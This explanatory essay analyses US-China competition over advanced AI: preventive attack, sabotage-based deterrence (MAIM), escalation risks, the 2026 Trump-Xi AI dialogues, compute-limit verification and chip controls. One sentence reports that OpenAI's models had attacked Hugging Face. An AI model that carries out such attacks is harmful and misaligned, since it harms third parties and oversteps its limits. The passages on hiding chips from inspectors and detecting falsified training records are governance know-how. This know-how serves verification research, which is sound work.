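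In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND argue that leaders would probably attack a rival only under narrow conditions. They would have to expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power sharply against them, and believe that an attack would delay the rival long enough to matter, with consequences they could tolerate.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that an American superintelligence will dominate their country. They think that bombing American data centres would cut this to 15%, but with a 10% risk of nuclear war. The attack makes sense only if they consider domination at least twice as bad as nuclear war. If secret sabotage would cut the chance of domination by the same amount with a 1% risk of nuclear war, it makes sense even if they consider domination only a fifth as bad as nuclear war. Sabotage is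 therefore much more tempting than an open attack.

### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it will either dominate them or lose control of an AI that threatens everyone. Either outcome gives the rivals good reason to sabotage the project, which should deter any state from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

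States could take measures ranging from espionage to strikes on data centres, and a conflict could escalate further. The death tolls in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Example | Who would probably die |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Recruiting an engineer to pass on plans | Almost nobody |
| Secret sabotage | Corrupting a training run | Nobody directly |
| Open cyberattack | Cutting off a data centre's power | People who depend on the same grid, such as hospital patients |
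| Air or missile strike | Destroying a data centre | Staff and neighbours, perhaps tens or hundreds |
| Wider war | Attacking ships, bases and power stations | Thousands to millions |
| Nuclear war | Attacking cities | Tens or hundreds of millions |

Most of the danger from an air strike comes from the risk of escalation. If a strike killed 100 people and carried a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million, the expected death toll from the war would be one million, 10,000 times the number killed by the strike itself.

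A leader who ordered such a strike would knowingly sacrifice the people in the building and risk the lives of everyone who might die in the war. Voters might not object much to the deaths in the building, since many Americans told Sagan and Valentino that they would accept the deaths of foreign civilians. They would have more reason to object to the risk of war, because the other side could retaliate against them.

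Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make MAIM less dangerous. Governments would state in advance how they would escalate, give each other some view into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives if an attack came, but they might also make an attack more likely, because a leader will find it easier to order a strike on a data centre in a desert, with a few dozen technicians inside, than on one in a suburb. Kahn's shelters raised the same problem in the Cold War.

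### What nuclear arsenals change

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons. No state has openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon, and the United States or China would risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other.

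But nuclear weapons do not protect every target. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has none, smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. It would be dangerous for a leader to infer from this that the United States or China would tolerate an attack on a few data centres, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and losing some bombers did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

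Superintelligence might threaten that ability. If Chinese leaders believed that an American system would soon be able to find and destroy all their missiles, they might feel they had to act while the missiles still worked. Leaders who accept Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AI would therefore have less reason to start a preventive war. The countermeasures he recommends, such as decoys and better-hidden submarines, would make a country less afraid of its rival's progress without harming anyone.

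### Why sabotage might not work

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Karl Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, argues that comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction threatens a state with retaliation if it attacks first, whereas MAIM threatens to attack a state for developing a technology. That is closer to bombing a country's nuclear programme before it has a bomb. The target could see the attack as unprovoked aggression and hit back.

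In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could tell when a rival was getting dangerously close to superintelligence, or that sabotage would do more than delay the rival. A better training method may leave no visible trace, unlike a missile launch, which satellites can detect within minutes.

The delay might also be short. If a country's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the American laboratories, destroying half of it sets the country back six months, and destroying 90% sets it back about 20 months. Even that would not stop a finished model if the developer had stored a copy elsewhere.

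Attacks on nuclear programmes have had similar limits. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq started a larger nuclear programme in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede some of these difficulties. They call preparing cyberattacks on data centres a "tame" problem, meaning a well-defined technical one. Watching a rival's projects, signalling intentions and deciding what should trigger an attack are "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and keep changing. Yet deterrence depends on solving the wicked ones. For example, if China decided to sabotage any American project that fully automated AI research, but the Americans didn't know this, they might provoke sabotage without meaning to.

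Aschenbrenner wants better security at the laboratories to protect the American lead from theft, but it would also leave China less able to see what they were doing. Chinese leaders who knew that a project was a year from success could wait and negotiate, but without that knowledge they might assume it was a month away.

Still, sabotage can deter even if it isn't certain to succeed. A government may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project with an even chance of being destroyed. A 20-month delay could also be very valuable if both sides used it to negotiate. MAIM is weakest as a permanent arrangement, because each side would have to keep finding and stopping the other's projects as they became smaller and easier to hide.

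### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks did not continue under Trump.

The American and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in September 2026. On September 20, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, when Xi was at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control"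 (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

By the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

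"Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as it does in the White House accord. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American model attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Chinese leaders might think the United States had begun an escalating campaign of sabotage. A quick, believable warning could stop them from retaliating. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*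 (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. But such arrangements can be fragile. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. If an AI channel also closed whenever relations got worse, the two countries would be without it when they most needed it.

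The September agreement did not require either country to slow its development of AI, limit training runs or admit inspectors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By October 2 Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and had instead announced the voluntary accord with American companies.

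In November Bessent described a somewhat more ambitious dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. Exchanging test methods could make both countries' AI safer without changing who is ahead, which may be why both found it acceptable. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue still included no commitment to slow down.

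Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

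The most specific result concerned weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not restrict how fast either country builds more powerful AI or stop a human from ordering an attack on a data centre.

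### What a limit would have to check

Some researchers want a much stronger agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it to halt progress towards superintelligence.

Scher and Barnett also helped to write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Countries would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. Someone who stayed just below the monitoring threshold could therefore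 do little harm with today's methods.

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so counting new chips is fairly practical. Finding those already sold is harder. Suppose a country has five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. If the missing 50,000 were H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

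But a site that size would be hard to hide. With cooling, 50,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 60,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the construction, the power lines and the heat. A country could spread the chips over many smaller sites, but it would have to connect them, and more people would know the secret.

Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to tell whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of their work. A developer would declare what it had trained, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the results matched. If a developer falsified 300 segments of its records, even inspectors with an independent 1% chance of checking each one would miss all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

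Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), recommend verifying compliance through several independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat. These include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still need development and testing. Whistleblowers would probably be less effective in China, where reporting a secret state project to foreigners could lead to a long prison sentence or worse.

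Progress in research would weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year, then in about two and a half years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce the same ability as a run of 10²⁶ today. An agreement would have to lower its limits regularly or also restrict some research. Restricting research is much harder because ideas don't take up space or use electricity that inspectors could detect.

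Imperfect verification can support an agreement in a trust dilemma, but only if each side can discover cheating early enough to respond. If a cheat needed 12 months to build superintelligence and inspectors usually found such projects within four, the other side would usually have at least eight months to object, restart its own programme or resort to sabotage. The threat of sabotage could therefore help to enforce an agreement. On-site inspectors would also give each side better evidence of whether the other had cheated, and so less reason to attack on a guess.

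### Keeping the lead with chips

The United States has so far put more effort into denying China chips than into agreeing on limits. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls again by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting computing power they could not buy. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own.

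Chip controls could widen an American lead. Unnamed sources in a November news report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres. If Chinese progress in general slowed by half as a result, a four-month American lead would grow to ten months within a year.

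A longer lead allows the leading country to be more cautious, but it has to choose to be. In the same interview, Bessent justified the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He did not suggest using it to give American laboratories more time for safety. A government that wanted that time could announce, for example, that its laboratories would spend half of any time they gained on testing. The Trump administration has made no such commitment.

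Controls may also make the commitment problem worse, because a country that expects its rival's lead to grow has more reason to act early. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Chinese blockade of the island would cut off the American laboratories' main supply. The less China gets from Taiwan's factories, the less it would lose from a blockade. A war over Taiwan would kill far more people than sabotage of a data centre. In most of the wargames published in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about 3,200 American troops died in the first three weeks of a Chinese invasion, without any use of nuclear weapons. China has many other reasons to want Taiwan and to fear a war over it, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether it acts.

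The United States could use its chip controls in a negotiation by offering China more chips on condition that they went to data centres open to inspectors. China would get the computing power it wants for its economy, and the United States would learn how China used it. But the American side kept chip controls out of the September talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

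### Neither a limit nor a war

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on its AI development. The US position is clearer, because its president rejected closer cooperation on safety. Xi has spoken more favourably about human control of AI, but China is behind, which makes restraint easier to favour, and he has not publicly offered to let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

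The US and Chinese governments have not behaved as if the lead were worth a war either. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. When allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia emerged in November, China's foreign ministry called them groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up in Shenzhen.

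This record shows more about how leaders see the danger now than about what they would do at the end of a race. Either side may have secretly sabotaged the other. Both governments also still have time. The four-month lead is too short to frighten Chinese leaders into an attack unless they expect superintelligence very soon, and American leaders have little reason to attack a country that is behind them. Burdette and Demelash's conditions would be much easier to meet if one side announced that its AI was months away from surpassing human scientists, or if the other found out that it was.
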